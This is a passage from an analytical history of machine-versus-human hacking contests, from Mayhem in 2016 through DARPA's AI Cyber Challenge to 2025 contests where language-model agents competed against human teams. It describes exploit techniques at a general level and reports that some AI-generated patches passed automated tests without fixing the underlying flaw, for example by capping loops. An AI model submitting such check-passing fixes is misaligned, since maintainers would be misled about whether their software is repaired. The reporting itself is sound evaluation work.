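DARPA had barred human help in the machine final, but DEF CON's organisers relaxed the rule and let some people work on Mayhem. None of these accounts describes anyone choosing Mayhem's attacks or patches. Even so, rewriting part of a system during a contest is more help than an autonomous entry would normally get.

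It is hard to know how many points Mayhem lost because of the fault. Under DARPA's formula, one extra exploit that worked against every rival could have added 200 points a round, so seven such rounds would have closed the gap to Samurai. Ned, who belonged to both PPP and the Mayhem team, said that "to this day" it was unclear how Mayhem would have done under equal conditions. These accounts come from people who had worked on Mayhem, speaking in a podcast published by its maker, so they had some reason to emphasise bad luck.

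The fault also fairly demonstrated a real weakness in Mayhem. Tyler describes PPP's own feed as having the same error, and the team still won easily. The fault is a distraction when judging how well Mayhem could find flaws with everything working as specified. But real networks are full of mislabelled data and undocumented changes, so a machine that needs an engineer to correct a reversed label is not ready to work in them alone.

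### What Mayhem did well

Brumley says Mayhem was ahead of some of the human teams for two of the three days. Rebert remembers it as second or third from last during the main part of the contest. LegitBS, which had no product to sell, also reported that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times.

The machine's most impressive exploit used a flaw that let an attacker write a single zero byte just outside the memory the program was supposed to write to. PPP's players knew this could crash the program, but a crash earned nothing, and they thought turning the flaw into an exploit that controlled the processor's registers would be very tedious.

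Vamosi's podcast describes how Mayhem did it. The zero replaced the last byte of an address stored in memory. If the address had ended in the value 92, for instance, it would now point 92 bytes lower. When the program later used this address to restore some saved variables, it loaded the wrong values, which made it vulnerable to a second attack that would not have worked before.

Eyre recalls what seems to be the same episode. George Hotz, famous for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, was playing for PPP and had found a bug that looked annoying to exploit. While he was still working on it, Mayhem began using the same bug against PPP.

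This was a success against a very strong opponent, on a task that suited a machine. Working out the exploit required tracking many exact values through several stages, which is tedious for people and easy for software. Hotz had also found the bug, so the machine's advantage was in exploiting it. One example can't show how often this happened, and the podcast gives no total for Mayhem's exploits.

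Rivals also copied Mayhem's patches. Copying was normally risky, because a team could hide a back door in its patch and then break into anyone who used it. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues explain that Mechanical Phish had put back doors in its patches in the machine final. PPP's players knew how Mayhem worked and were confident that its patches had no back doors, so they installed the ones that looked good. Tyler saw other teams doing the same.

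Rival teams copied Mayhem's patches, which suggests that at least some of the patches were good, though PPP's copying also reflected inside knowledge. The copying cannot have helped Mayhem's rank, because every rival that installed a good patch was then protected too.

### A machine playing alongside people

Shellphish was the only team to qualify for both contests, and it brought Mechanical Phish to play alongside its human members. The machine recorded how the players interacted with a program and started its own search from those interactions. For example, a person might work out how to log in, choose a menu option and reach a rarely used feature. The machine's fuzzer could then alter that sequence without first having to find it by trial and error.

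Shoshitaishvili and the other Shellphish authors report that the machine found more than half of the combined team's vulnerabilities by building on human input, and that it could not have found some of them without that help. The team put the arrangement together hastily, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues describe the published code for it as "written under fire at DEFCON".

Shellphish came tenth, and Vamosi wonders whether this means combining people and machines made little difference. It's impossible to tell from the rank alone, because nobody knows where the same people would have finished without Mechanical Phish.

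The qualifier offers a rough comparison. Ten of the 2016 finalists were among the top 12 teams in CTFtime's table for the May qualifier. Among these ten, Shellphish placed eighth in the qualifier and sixth in the final. The machine may have contributed to this small improvement, but places changed a lot between the two events anyway. Samurai, for example, fell from third in the qualifier to fourteenth in the final, just ahead of Mayhem.

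Rebert pointed out that a mixed team's good result could come from good people or from a good system. The share of flaws the machine found is more informative here than the rank, but that figure comes from the machine's own developers and doesn't show how many of those flaws the players would have found themselves a little later.

### Last place or close to human teams?

Both descriptions are accurate. Mayhem's last place is the simplest evidence that the best machine of 2016 could not yet match elite human teams. It is much weaker evidence of how Mayhem compared with ordinary hackers, because all its opponents had come through a difficult selection process. Mayhem might have beaten many of the teams that failed to qualify, but it never played the qualifier, so there is no result to check.

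Brumley called Mayhem "competitive", which is reasonable if he meant competitive with the lower half of the table. Mayhem briefly outscored several excellent teams and finished close behind them. But because of the scoring, the final margin may understate the difference in ability, and the contest ran on a platform that DARPA had designed for machines. DEF CON's usual game, with its different processors and full operating systems, would have been much harder for Mayhem.

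Some conditions worked against Mayhem, including the small number of very hard programs and the faulty feed, while the simplified platform helped it. Nobody measured the size of these effects, so they may not cancel out. Luck also mattered because there were only about eight programs. A different selection might have contained more flaws like the one-byte bug, or none.

The match showed that a machine could find and exploit flaws in software written to challenge the world's best players, occasionally before they did. It did not give a reliable estimate of how far behind machines were, and a single result cannot show how fast they were catching up. A rematch with a working traffic feed would have helped measure both.

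## 2017 to 2022: years without a public rematch

DARPA never held a second Cyber Grand Challenge, and no public contest from 2017 to 2022 repeated the 2016 match between a machine and elite human teams. Evidence of whether machines were catching up came instead from research papers, customers' purchases, and a series of Chinese contests little known in the West.

### Why DARPA stopped

In his 2022 essay "Robot Hacking Games", Schneier wrote that DARPA had "inexplicably" failed to repeat the event. Dakota Cary, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had already offered an explanation in a 2021 report with the same title. Cary wrote that DARPA never planned a second contest, because its grand challenges are meant to spur innovation and find the best technology at a single point in time.

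This can't be the whole explanation. DARPA ran its driverless vehicle challenge in 2004, 2005 and 2007, as Vamosi notes in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, and could have repeated the hacking contest too. Instead, it split the research into separate programmes. One worked on small patches for existing software. Another aimed to find computers that criminals had hijacked, break into them through publicly known flaws and remove the malicious software. A third, CHESS, combined people with machines. Cary thinks this split left the security community without a shared event to focus on and gave researchers less reason to build complete systems.

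ForAllSecure won a contract to deploy Mayhem on Defense Department systems, and other finalists sold their machines to security companies. But five years after the final, Cary found that organisations were using such tools mainly to find flaws. The machines weren't trustworthy enough to install patches by themselves, and most exploits still required manual work.

### Better parts

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking?*, surveyed research on finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, all of which faced obstacles. American Fuzzy Lop, a popular fuzzer, altered inputs without knowing what syntax a program expected. Researchers built versions of it that chose more carefully which inputs to alter. Early exploit generators needed a program's source code. Later ones did not, but they mostly tried to seize control of a program, which new defences were making harder. Many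 repair tools left the flaw in place and instead blocked dangerous inputs or returned the program to an earlier safe state.

Ji and colleagues thought that future systems would be "inseparable from machine learning", although they listed slowness and high cost as its drawbacks. *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser and Garriott, 2021), another CSET report, describes one step in this direction, a fuzzer called NeuFuzz that used deep learning. On a range of file types, it produced three times as many crashing inputs as an adapted open-source fuzzer. Many crashing inputs can come from the same flaw, so NeuFuzz may not have found three times as many flaws.

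Results like these don't show how a machine would rank in a contest. A machine built from the best parts available in 2021 might have beaten the Mayhem of 2016 easily and still finished last at DEF CON.

### Adding people to the machine

According to Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Merge Human and Computer Cyber Defenders* (2018), programme manager Dustin Fraze got the idea for CHESS at the 2016 contest while watching Shellphish use its machine, Mechanical Phish, alongside human players. DARPA said in its announcement, *Applying Computer-Human Collaboration to Accelerate Detection of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2018), that experts needed hundreds or even thousands of hours to find each new vulnerability. Automatic tools were faster but could handle only a few types of flaw without human help.

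Several members of Shellphish had already measured how much human help benefited an automated system. In *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues modified Mechanical Phish to send small tasks to people. They hired 183 workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and required no knowledge of computer science.

The machine showed each worker a short description of a program, some examples of earlier sessions and a window for typing into the program. The worker had to make the program do something it had not done before. If the program played rock-paper-scissors, for example, a worker might try to win, or type a move that no earlier player had used. The machine kept any input that reached new code and passed it to the fuzzer.

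The researchers tested several combinations on 85 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, running each for eight hours.

| Configuration | Programs crashed |
|---|---:|
| Untrained workers alone | 0 |
| Untrained workers and five computing professionals | 1 |
| Fuzzer alone | 28 |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 56 |

With help from untrained workers, the full machine found 56 bugs instead of 36, a gain of 55%, even though the workers found none by themselves. The workers cost about $1,100 across all the experiments, or $55 for each additional bug.

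All 20 additional bugs were in programs the researchers had classed as semantically complex, which meant that a person could reason about what the program was for. One of the 85 programs took pizza orders and expected the customer to choose a crust, then cheese, then toppings. The automatic tools reached 19% of its code, while people reached 52%. In programs without this kind of meaning, such as a compression tool, the machine found five bugs with or without human help.

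The gain would probably have been smaller on a wider range of software. The researchers chose the 85 programs from a set of 250 because people could read and type their inputs. Every program was small and certain to contain at least one flaw, and the experiment counted crashes rather than working exploits or patches. Still, it showed that the machines couldn't use the meaning of the words on the screen.

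Yan Shoshitaishvili, the paper's lead author, continued this work under CHESS at Arizona State University (ASU). According to ASU, the new system, CHECRS, was supposed to learn from its human helpers as well as give them tasks. DARPA planned 42 months of research in three phases and tested the systems on challenge sets designed for the programme, which the *ACES Phase 1 Report* describes. Outsiders therefore got no new scoreboard for comparing the systems with human teams.

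### China's Robot Hacking Games

While DARPA moved on, Chinese organisers copied its contest. Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a Chinese government think tank, had called Mayhem's brief lead over some human teams in 2016 the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity", after the Google DeepMind program that beat the go champion Lee Sedol that March. The comparison overstated Mayhem's performance, since it finished last, but Cary reports that Xu's recommendations influenced Chinese policy.

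The first International Robot Hacking Game took place in Wuhan in late 2017, with server racks decorated like those in Las Vegas. Twenty-two teams competed, including one each from the United States, Russia and Ukraine. One of the foreign teams had reached DARPA's final. The National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military academy, won. Someone familiar with the event told Cary that one of the losing Chinese teams had simply copied code published by a participant in DARPA's contest.

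By September 2021, China had held at least seven such competitions, or a dozen including preliminary rounds. After the first competition, all the teams were Chinese, from universities, the military and companies such as Baidu and Tencent. The prizes were small, about $50,000 compared with $250,000 in private-sector contests. But Cary says political pressure gave institutions another reason to take part. The military also took a larger role in running the events.

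Most of the contests seem to have been for machines only. Cary describes one exception, the 2021 Zongheng Cup, run by a military laboratory, in which each side in a game of capture the flag had two people and an automated system. This is closer to Shellphish's arrangement at DEF CON than to Mayhem's. Cary reports no event in which a machine alone faced human teams.

Cary's report identifies the first winner but gives no scores, numbers of flaws found or measure of the programs' difficulty, so it is impossible to tell whether the machines of 2021 were better than those of 2017. Schneier, who learned of the contests from Cary's report, pointed out that the details were available only in Chinese and that the military presumably controlled how much became public.

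Even the entrants' methods are uncertain. Schneier thought that most were "certainly" using modern machine learning by 2022, but Cary wrote in an endnote that no entrant in either the American or the Chinese contests had used it. Cary's claim is too broad, because Musser and Garriott report that Mayhem used machine learning in 2016 to generate fake attacks that wasted its rivals' time. Schneier cites no evidence for his claim, nor does Cary for the one about the Chinese teams.

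### What people expected

Brumley, who had led the team behind Mayhem, published a table in 2018 comparing human and machine hackers. He credited humans with abstraction, intuition and creativity, and machines with precision, brute force and scalability.

For Brumley, intuition meant sensing which part of a program looked tricky enough to deserve attention, and creativity meant inventing new types of attack. One such type is the timing attack, in which an attacker learns something about a secret from how long a program takes to answer. A machine would look only for the types of flaw that people had programmed it to find, but it could look for them everywhere. Mayhem's search of Debian had taken about five minutes of computing time per program and had cost 28 cents per new bug and $21 per working exploit.

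The table was a good description of the machines Brumley had built but a vague forecast, because it gave no date by which machines might gain any of the human strengths. It also did not cover machines that could learn what to look for without a programmer listing it.

Schneier guessed that machines would routinely win within about a decade of 2016. He reasoned that the technologies behind AI improve every year while people stay much the same, so machines should eventually pass them, as they had in chess and go. This is a reasonable argument that machines will win at some point, but the date depends on how fast they improve, and Schneier had no way to measure that. By 2022 he no longer knew whether his guess was on track.

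Two policy reports from CSET predicted modest change. In *Automating Cyber Attacks*, Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) examined the steps of an attack and concluded that machine learning would not fundamentally alter them "in the near- to mid-term". Ordinary automation already worked well for most attackers, and few people were expert in both machine learning and hacking. Attackers also needed data about a target's network to train a system, but they often had to break in to get that data, and by then they might not need the system.

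Buchanan and colleagues were more open to surprises over longer periods. They thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, could eventually be "a game-changer", and it had already surprised people in games. Less than two years before a machine beat top go players, some experts thought such a victory was a decade away. Observers then predicted that machines would need five years to win at the video game StarCraft II, but DeepMind's system reached grandmaster level in eighteen months. Buchanan and colleagues therefore thought it unwise to rule out a usable system for attackers within a few years.

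In June 2021, Musser and Garriott expected gains in defence to be "incremental rather than transformative". They defined a transformative technology as one that reduced the number of threats needing a human response or meaningfully changed how defenders worked. Their forecast was clearer than most of the period, but it made an exception for major breakthroughs and set no deadline. They also reported that experts disagreed about whether entrants in a new Cyber Grand Challenge would find more use for machine learning than the 2016 entrants had.

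### What a forecaster could infer from the silence

The lack of a rematch was very weak evidence of slow progress, because DARPA probably wouldn't have repeated the event whether progress was fast or slow. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster thought fast and slow progress equally likely, and gave DARPA a 20% chance of holding another contest if progress was fast and 10% if it was slow. The absence of a contest should have lowered the forecaster's probability of fast progress only from 50% to 47%.

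How customers used the technology was better evidence. If machines had learned to find, exploit and repair flaws reliably, somebody would probably have been selling a complete system by 2021, and Cary knew of none. Secret systems may have existed, but the public evidence suggested that complete systems built on the 2016 methods were improving slowly. A forecaster who extended that trend would have had good reason to think a decade was too short.

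A forecast made in these years had to allow for new methods. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gave machines a 5% chance of routinely beating humans by 2026 with existing methods and a 40% chance if a much better method appeared, and thought such a method 20% likely to appear. The overall probability is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. Two-thirds of that comes from a method the forecaster could not yet describe, so someone who studied only fuzzers and symbolic execution would have missed most of the total.

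The new method turned out to be language models. Both CSET reports discussed GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, but only as a tool for writing text. Buchanan and colleagues thought it could help attackers write deceptive emails, and Musser and Garriott suggested that defenders could use it to produce fake documents to mislead intruders. Neither report mentioned that a later language model might run hacking tools itself.

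This would have been hard to predict from GPT-3 alone, but the 2017 experiment offered a clue. The untrained workers had helped by reading a description, understanding what a program was for and typing something sensible. A model trained on enormous amounts of text might plausibly learn to do the same, and it wouldn't need data from the victim's network to start. A forecaster who noticed this in 2020 still couldn't have known when, or whether, such a model would be good enough.

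The sensible response was to allow for much earlier and much later dates, and Schneier could have done so while keeping 2026 as his central guess. The go and StarCraft forecasts had been too slow, but Buchanan and colleagues chose those examples because they were surprises. Other forecasts had been too fast. Cary notes that articles published after the 2016 final expected automation to transform cybersecurity, but the complete systems they anticipated were still missing five years later. In October 2025, Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents were getting better at every phase of a cyberattack "faster than most of us expected".

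## 2023 to August 2025: the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to hacking contests in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for machines that find and repair flaws in open-source software. No human teams took part, so the results show how much the machines improved but not how they would have ranked against people.

Language models were the main new technology in the contest. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it, and DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes. Some of the seven finalists had also competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Shellphish, for example, had come third in the 2016 final, and Trail of Bits had failed to qualify for it because its patches ran too slowly.

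### What the machines had to do

The organisers planted flaws in real projects such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. For the final, they built on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes important open-source software. OSS-Fuzz projects come with harnesses, small programs that each feed an input to one part of the software, such as the text extractor in a PDF library. To prove a flaw, a machine had to supply an input that made a harness crash, hang or run out of memory.

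The final had two main kinds of task. In a full scan, a machine had 12 hours to search a whole project. In a delta scan, it received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find any flaw the change had introduced. Having the change greatly narrowed the search. Wireshark has 4.9 million lines of code, while the changes that contained planted flaws ran from 163 to 1,407 lines.

A patch earned more points than a proof because it is worth more to the software's maintainers. A patch submitted 45 minutes into a six-hour task earned 5.6 of a possible six points. Machines could also score by identifying which warnings from other analysis tools were genuine, and by grouping the proof, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw, though they lost points for a wrong grouping.

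For each task, the organisers then multiplied the machine's points by an accuracy factor, which Zhang and colleagues give as

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were right. A machine with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, and one with 40% lost 13%. The rule left room for experiments but discouraged flooding maintainers with bad reports.

### What people expected of language models

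In 2021, experts disagreed about whether a new contest would use more machine learning than the 2016 one. The AI Cyber Challenge did, since all seven finalists built language models into their machines, but DARPA had made this likely by arranging free access to the models.

The people involved mostly described their expectations in hindsight. Programme manager Andrew Carney said in DARPA's semifinal announcement (2024) that at the start "we didn't know if our hypothesis would be proven". Taesoo Kim, a professor on the winning team, told Georgia Tech (2025) that "as hackers we started this competition as AI skeptics". DARPA staff recalled competitors realising along the way that AI had "a ton to add". Kathleen Fisher, director of the DARPA office in charge, told reporters that the contest had "fundamentally changed our understanding of what is possible", according to Axios.

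None of these remarks contains a number or a deadline, so they can't be graded as forecasts. People who have just won or funded a successful contest may also exaggerate their earlier doubts.

The machines' designs are better evidence of the teams' beliefs, because the teams had to commit to them before seeing the results. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), published the day before DARPA announced the winner, describes differences in the finalists' philosophies, including whether AI should replace or supplement traditional tools. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzing to find flaws and gave language models minor jobs, such as writing starting inputs. Trail of Bits used models only where traditional tools fell short, and avoided the most advanced reasoning models. Theori let language-model agents run most of the process.

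### The semifinal of August 2024

DARPA received nearly 40 machines for the semifinal at DEF CON and ran each on the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. Trail of Bits (2024) describes strict limits on time and budget.

The organisers had planted 59 flaws, of which the machines together found 22 (37%) and repaired 15 (25%). They found flaws in all five projects and repaired some in four. Eleven of the repairs were to C code and four to Java. These totals combine the successes of every machine, so any single machine probably did much worse.

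The machines also found one flaw that nobody had planted. Trail of Bits (2024) credits Team Atlanta's machine with discovering that SQLite3 could crash by trying to use a memory address that pointed nowhere. The team reported the flaw and SQLite's developers fixed it, according to Openwall (2024), which hosts security mailing lists.

The seven best teams won $2 million each and had a year to improve their machines. They also got three unscored practice rounds between April and June 2025, which exposed faults in the machines and the organisers' systems.

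### The final

The scored round began in late June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The rules prohibited teams from interacting with their machines during play (Trail of Bits, 2025).

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the machines analysed more than 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal.

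Some accounts say the machines found 77% of the planted flaws and repaired 61%. These figures come from DARPA's first announcement, which put the number of planted flaws at 70. DARPA later corrected this to 63 after what it called "further review", while the numbers found and repaired stayed the same. The machines repaired 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of those they found. DARPA's page wrongly describes the 68% as the share of identified flaws that the machines patched.

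DARPA also counted 18 real flaws, 12 of them in Java, and 11 patches for real flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. DARPA's figures were probably provisional, because Carney said in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* that more information would follow once disclosure was complete.

Every finalist found at least one real flaw, which is good evidence that the machines could do more than solve prepared problems. But the flaws varied in importance, and many of those in Java made a program run out of memory or stack space. An attacker might use such a flaw to take a service offline, which is much less serious than taking control of it.

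Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report, list the results by team.

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Correct patches | Accurate submissions | Spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 91% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 89% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 44% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 54% | $75,400 |
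| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 95% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 89% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 43% | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty of 16.3 points, so its inaccurate submissions cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

The scores reflect reliability at least as much as skill. The machines from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early, but both stopped working partway through the round. Lacrosse's machine crashed after running out of computing resources. The machine from 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many flaws as the winner, but because of a bug in its patch submission system, it got credit for only three patches.

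Zhang and colleagues, who include members of finalist teams and the organising team, estimate that a machine that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. An idle machine could have come third in 2016, so in both contests the ranking was a poor guide to how advanced the machines were.

### What $152 paid for

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define the figure more precisely as the cost of one success of any kind, such as a proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a correct grouping, so it is not the cost of finding and repairing a flaw.

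The seven teams spent about $359,000 in the final, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 per success, the full $359,000 would have paid for about 2,360 successes, so the count of successes probably included many proofs of the same flaw. Lacrosse's machine generated more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed.

Dividing the total by the 99 correct patches in the table gives about $3,600 per patch. Theori spent the least per patch, about $1,600. These figures include finding the flaws and failed attempts, but not two years of engineering. Even so, $3,600 is modest for a flaw that might otherwise take an expert weeks, though it is unknown whether these flaws would have taken that long.

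### Inside the winning machine

Team Atlanta's researchers came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Their machine, Atlantis, followed roughly the same sequence as Mayhem had in 2016, but used language models at many points.

When a task arrived, ordinary software compiled the project, located its harnesses and allotted a share of the remaining budget. A full scan typically got about 1,500 processor cores, and a delta scan, which had half the time, got about 3,000.

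The search began with fuzzing. For C projects, Atlantis ran three different fuzzers because each worked poorly on some programs, and it switched to a more stable one if a faster one kept failing. The team had collected sample inputs from more than 400 open-source projects and sorted them into 90 categories, such as database queries and web pages. A language model read each harness, identified the kind of input it took and picked suitable samples. Models also wrote short programs that generated new inputs in the right format.

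Symbolic execution again handled the narrow checks that stop a fuzzer. It needed more preparation than on DECREE, the simplified operating system of 2016, because ordinary C programs use many library functions. The tool that Team Atlanta adapted supported only 30 functions from the standard C library. Before the contest, the team used a language model to write descriptions of missing functions and added 13 of them to the tool. The model's descriptions were often wrong and had to be corrected by hand, so the team didn't have Atlantis generate them automatically during the final.

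One part of Atlantis relied on language models for nearly everything. The models traced which functions called which, identified code that looked flawed, and listed the lines an input would have to reach to trigger the flaw. They then wrote inputs, or programs that produced inputs, meant to reach those lines.

The fuzzer also used these suggestions to choose inputs, but not every time. In half of its choices, it favoured inputs that had reached many of the listed lines. In a quarter, it picked at random from the inputs that had reached at least one, and in the remaining quarter it chose without using the suggestions. The team limited their use partly because the models sometimes pointed to the wrong place.

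Whenever an input caused a crash, ordinary software ran that input again in a copy of the organisers' environment. In a delta scan, it also checked that the old version of the code did not crash on the same input. It then compared records of where each crash had happened and discarded likely duplicates.

Language models did most of the patching. Atlantis had eight patching agents, which read the crash report, searched the code for the cause and proposed a change. Ordinary software compiled the changed program, tried the crashing input again and ran the project's tests. If something failed, most of the agents could use the error message to try again. Atlantis submitted the first patch that passed, because it would have lost points by waiting for a better one.

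The team used several agents because none was best at everything. In a rehearsal on 22 flaws, the strongest agent repaired 20. Aider, a simple open-source coding assistant, repaired one of the remaining two, and two of the team's weaker agents repaired the other.

### How much the language models added

Kim and colleagues identified which parts of Atlantis had produced 118 proofs that passed the organisers' automatic checks. An ordinary fuzzer produced 49% of them, and 8% came from sample inputs supplied with the projects. The two parts of the main search engine that used language models most produced only 13% between them. Most of the rest came from separate components for C and Java, which combined fuzzing with language models.

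These percentages probably understate what the models contributed because, as with Mayhem's bugs in 2016, they credit only the component that took the last step. A model might write an input that gets past a difficult check, and the fuzzer might then change a few bytes and get credit for the crash. Some of the logs were also incomplete.

Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, without a language model, three times on each relevant harness for up to six hours at a time. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Together, the contest machines found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed, about two-fifths of all the flaws they found.

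Some of these 22 flaws could be reached only through compressed data. Changing random bytes in a compressed file usually corrupts it, so the program rejects the file before reaching the flaw. A language model can read the code, work out how the program handles the unpacked data, and write a script that compresses a suitable input correctly. Untrained workers had given Mechanical Phish similar help in 2017.

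Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the machines were given the lines that had changed. The models were therefore most clearly useful when the search had already been narrowed.

The Java results support the idea that language models were decisive. Most Java tasks came early, before the machines started failing, so the scores are easier to compare. Theori's agents earned 31.6 points for finding flaws in Java, while the fuzzing-based machine from 42-b3yond-6ug earned 21.1. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, which added only language models to a basic fuzzer, earned 29.7.

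Zhang and colleagues tested how well Claude Code, a general coding agent, could patch the flaws using the Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. Given a working proof of each flaw, it correctly patched 33 of the 63 for a total of about $120 in model fees. The comparison favours Claude Code because the contest machines had to find the flaws first. It still suggests that by 2025 a general-purpose agent could do much of this work without two years of specialised engineering.

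Correctness was a bigger problem than cost. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check. Some patches stopped a program from hanging by limiting how many times a loop could run, without fixing the reason the loop never ended. Similarly, the patches Atlantis submitted for 42 flaws passed the available tests, but the organisers gave credit for only 31 after inspecting them by hand.

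In the library example, a patch that locked out honest members would still pass a test that checked only whether strangers could get in. A maintainer who installed these machines' patches without reading them would eventually install a bad one.

### Comparing the two rounds

Discovery rose from 37% to 86%, and repair from 25% to 68%. DARPA presents these increases as a sign of how much the technology had advanced in a year. Better technology surely explains some of the improvement, but nearly everything else about the contest changed too.

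Finalists could use models that did not exist at the time of the semifinal, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They also had far more to spend on development. DARPA lists $5,000 in language-model credits per team for the semifinal, compared with $50,000 from each of three companies for the final. The semifinal machines ran inside a tightly restricted environment, whereas the finalists set up their own on Microsoft's cloud.

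The rules also became more favourable to the machines. In the semifinal, a machine could submit a patch only for a flaw it had itself proved, which penalised machines that were good at repair but poor at discovery. The final dropped this requirement and included delta scans, which contained 30 of the 63 planted flaws.

The flaws themselves may have been easier to find in the final. The organisers deliberately made some of the flaws in C code easy for a fuzzer to find, because they wanted to test patching and the handling of duplicates. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary fuzzer found 54% of the final's planted flaws, while nearly 40 machines together had found only 37% of those in the semifinal. The fuzzer ran in ideal laboratory conditions, so this doesn't prove that the final was easier, but it makes the jump to 86% much weaker evidence of progress in AI.

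The smaller number of machines in the final worked in the opposite direction. The semifinal total combined the finds of nearly 40 machines and the final total those of only seven, so the final had fewer chances for a lucky find. But these were the seven best teams from the semifinal, and several of the others may have contributed little.

The machines repaired a larger share of the planted flaws in the final than in the semifinal, mostly because they found a larger share. They repaired 15 of the 22 they found in the semifinal (68%) and 43 of the 54 they found in the final (80%). The share of flaws found rose by a factor of 2.3 and the share of those repaired by a factor of 1.2, so the overall repair rate rose by a factor of about 2.7.

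The final doesn't show the limit of what the technology could do in mid-2025. Five of the seven teams spent less than a quarter of their language-model budgets, and several machines missed easy flaws because they had crashed or couldn't build the software. Running the 2025 machines on the semifinal's flaws would better measure a year's progress, provided the newer models had not seen the solutions in training.

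## February to July 2025: language-model agents enter human contests

While the AI Cyber Challenge finalists prepared for a contest without human opponents, other AI systems began competing against people. Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025. In March, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, helped open two large online contests to AI agents. These agents worked on the same puzzles as the human teams and, unlike Mayhem in 2016, didn't need a special operating system. Their results varied widely from one contest to the next.

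### Twenty puzzles in 48 hours

Palisade and Hack The Box, a company that runs an online platform for practising hacking, held their AI vs Humans contest on 14–16 March 2025. Petrov and Volkov, who organised it for Palisade, call it the first public contest between fully autonomous agents and experienced human teams. But Mayhem had already competed against human teams at DEF CON in 2016, although it did not use a language model.

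The organisers wanted to make it easy for AI teams to take part. All 20 puzzles involved cryptography or reverse engineering, and an agent could solve them without contacting a remote server. The announcement on CTFtime gave the difficulty as "Very Easy to Medium" and the prize pool as $7,500.

| Agent | Puzzles solved | Place |
|---|---:|---:|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 21 |
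| FCT | 19 | 30 |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 66 |

According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 puzzles. No AI entry did, so none could place higher than 20th. Fourteen teams solved 19 puzzles and were ranked by speed. The AI entry CAI was the fastest of them and placed 20th.

Extra engineering made little difference here. The startup that built CAI had spent about 500 hours on its design. Palisade gave off-the-shelf Claude Code a prompt about hacking contests and finished one place behind CAI. The person who entered Imperturbable spent 17 hours modifying existing agents and adjusting their prompts, for example to stop the model from guessing flags.

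CAI played for only three of the 48 hours. *CAI* (2025) reports that the agent was in sixth place when its makers stopped it, so about 14 teams must have passed it later by solving the last puzzle. The paper describes the agent as "mostly autonomous" with minimal human supervision but doesn't explain what the supervisors did, so CAI may not have been a strictly autonomous entry.

Nobody has established why every AI entry failed on the same puzzle. Hack The Box guessed that they failed because players had to inspect the program's memory while it ran, or because its code was too scrambled. The memory explanation depends on agents only reading code, but Claude Code can also run programs. Anthropic notes that the puzzle was also the hardest for people, and that only about 14% of human teams solved it. At least three of the agents that solved 19 puzzles used Claude, so their failures on the remaining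 one weren't independent.

### Reconciling the counts

Petrov and Volkov list six AI teams with seven agents, because Palisade ran two, but Hack The Box and Anthropic count eight AI teams. Hack The Box says five of them solved 19 puzzles, while Petrov and Volkov say four did. Claude was presumably the agent listed in the table as FCT, the only entry from a leading AI developer. Anthropic reports that Claude came 30th overall and fourth among the AI teams, but the table places FCT 30th overall and third among the AI teams.

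One more AI team with 19 puzzles, somewhere between 22nd and 29th place, would explain all these differences.

Petrov and Volkov count 158 active teams, 152 of them human, while Anthropic gives a total of 161. Counting Palisade's two agents separately and adding the missing AI team would raise 158 to 160, leaving one team unexplained. With either total, 20th place is within the top 13%.

### A harder contest a week later

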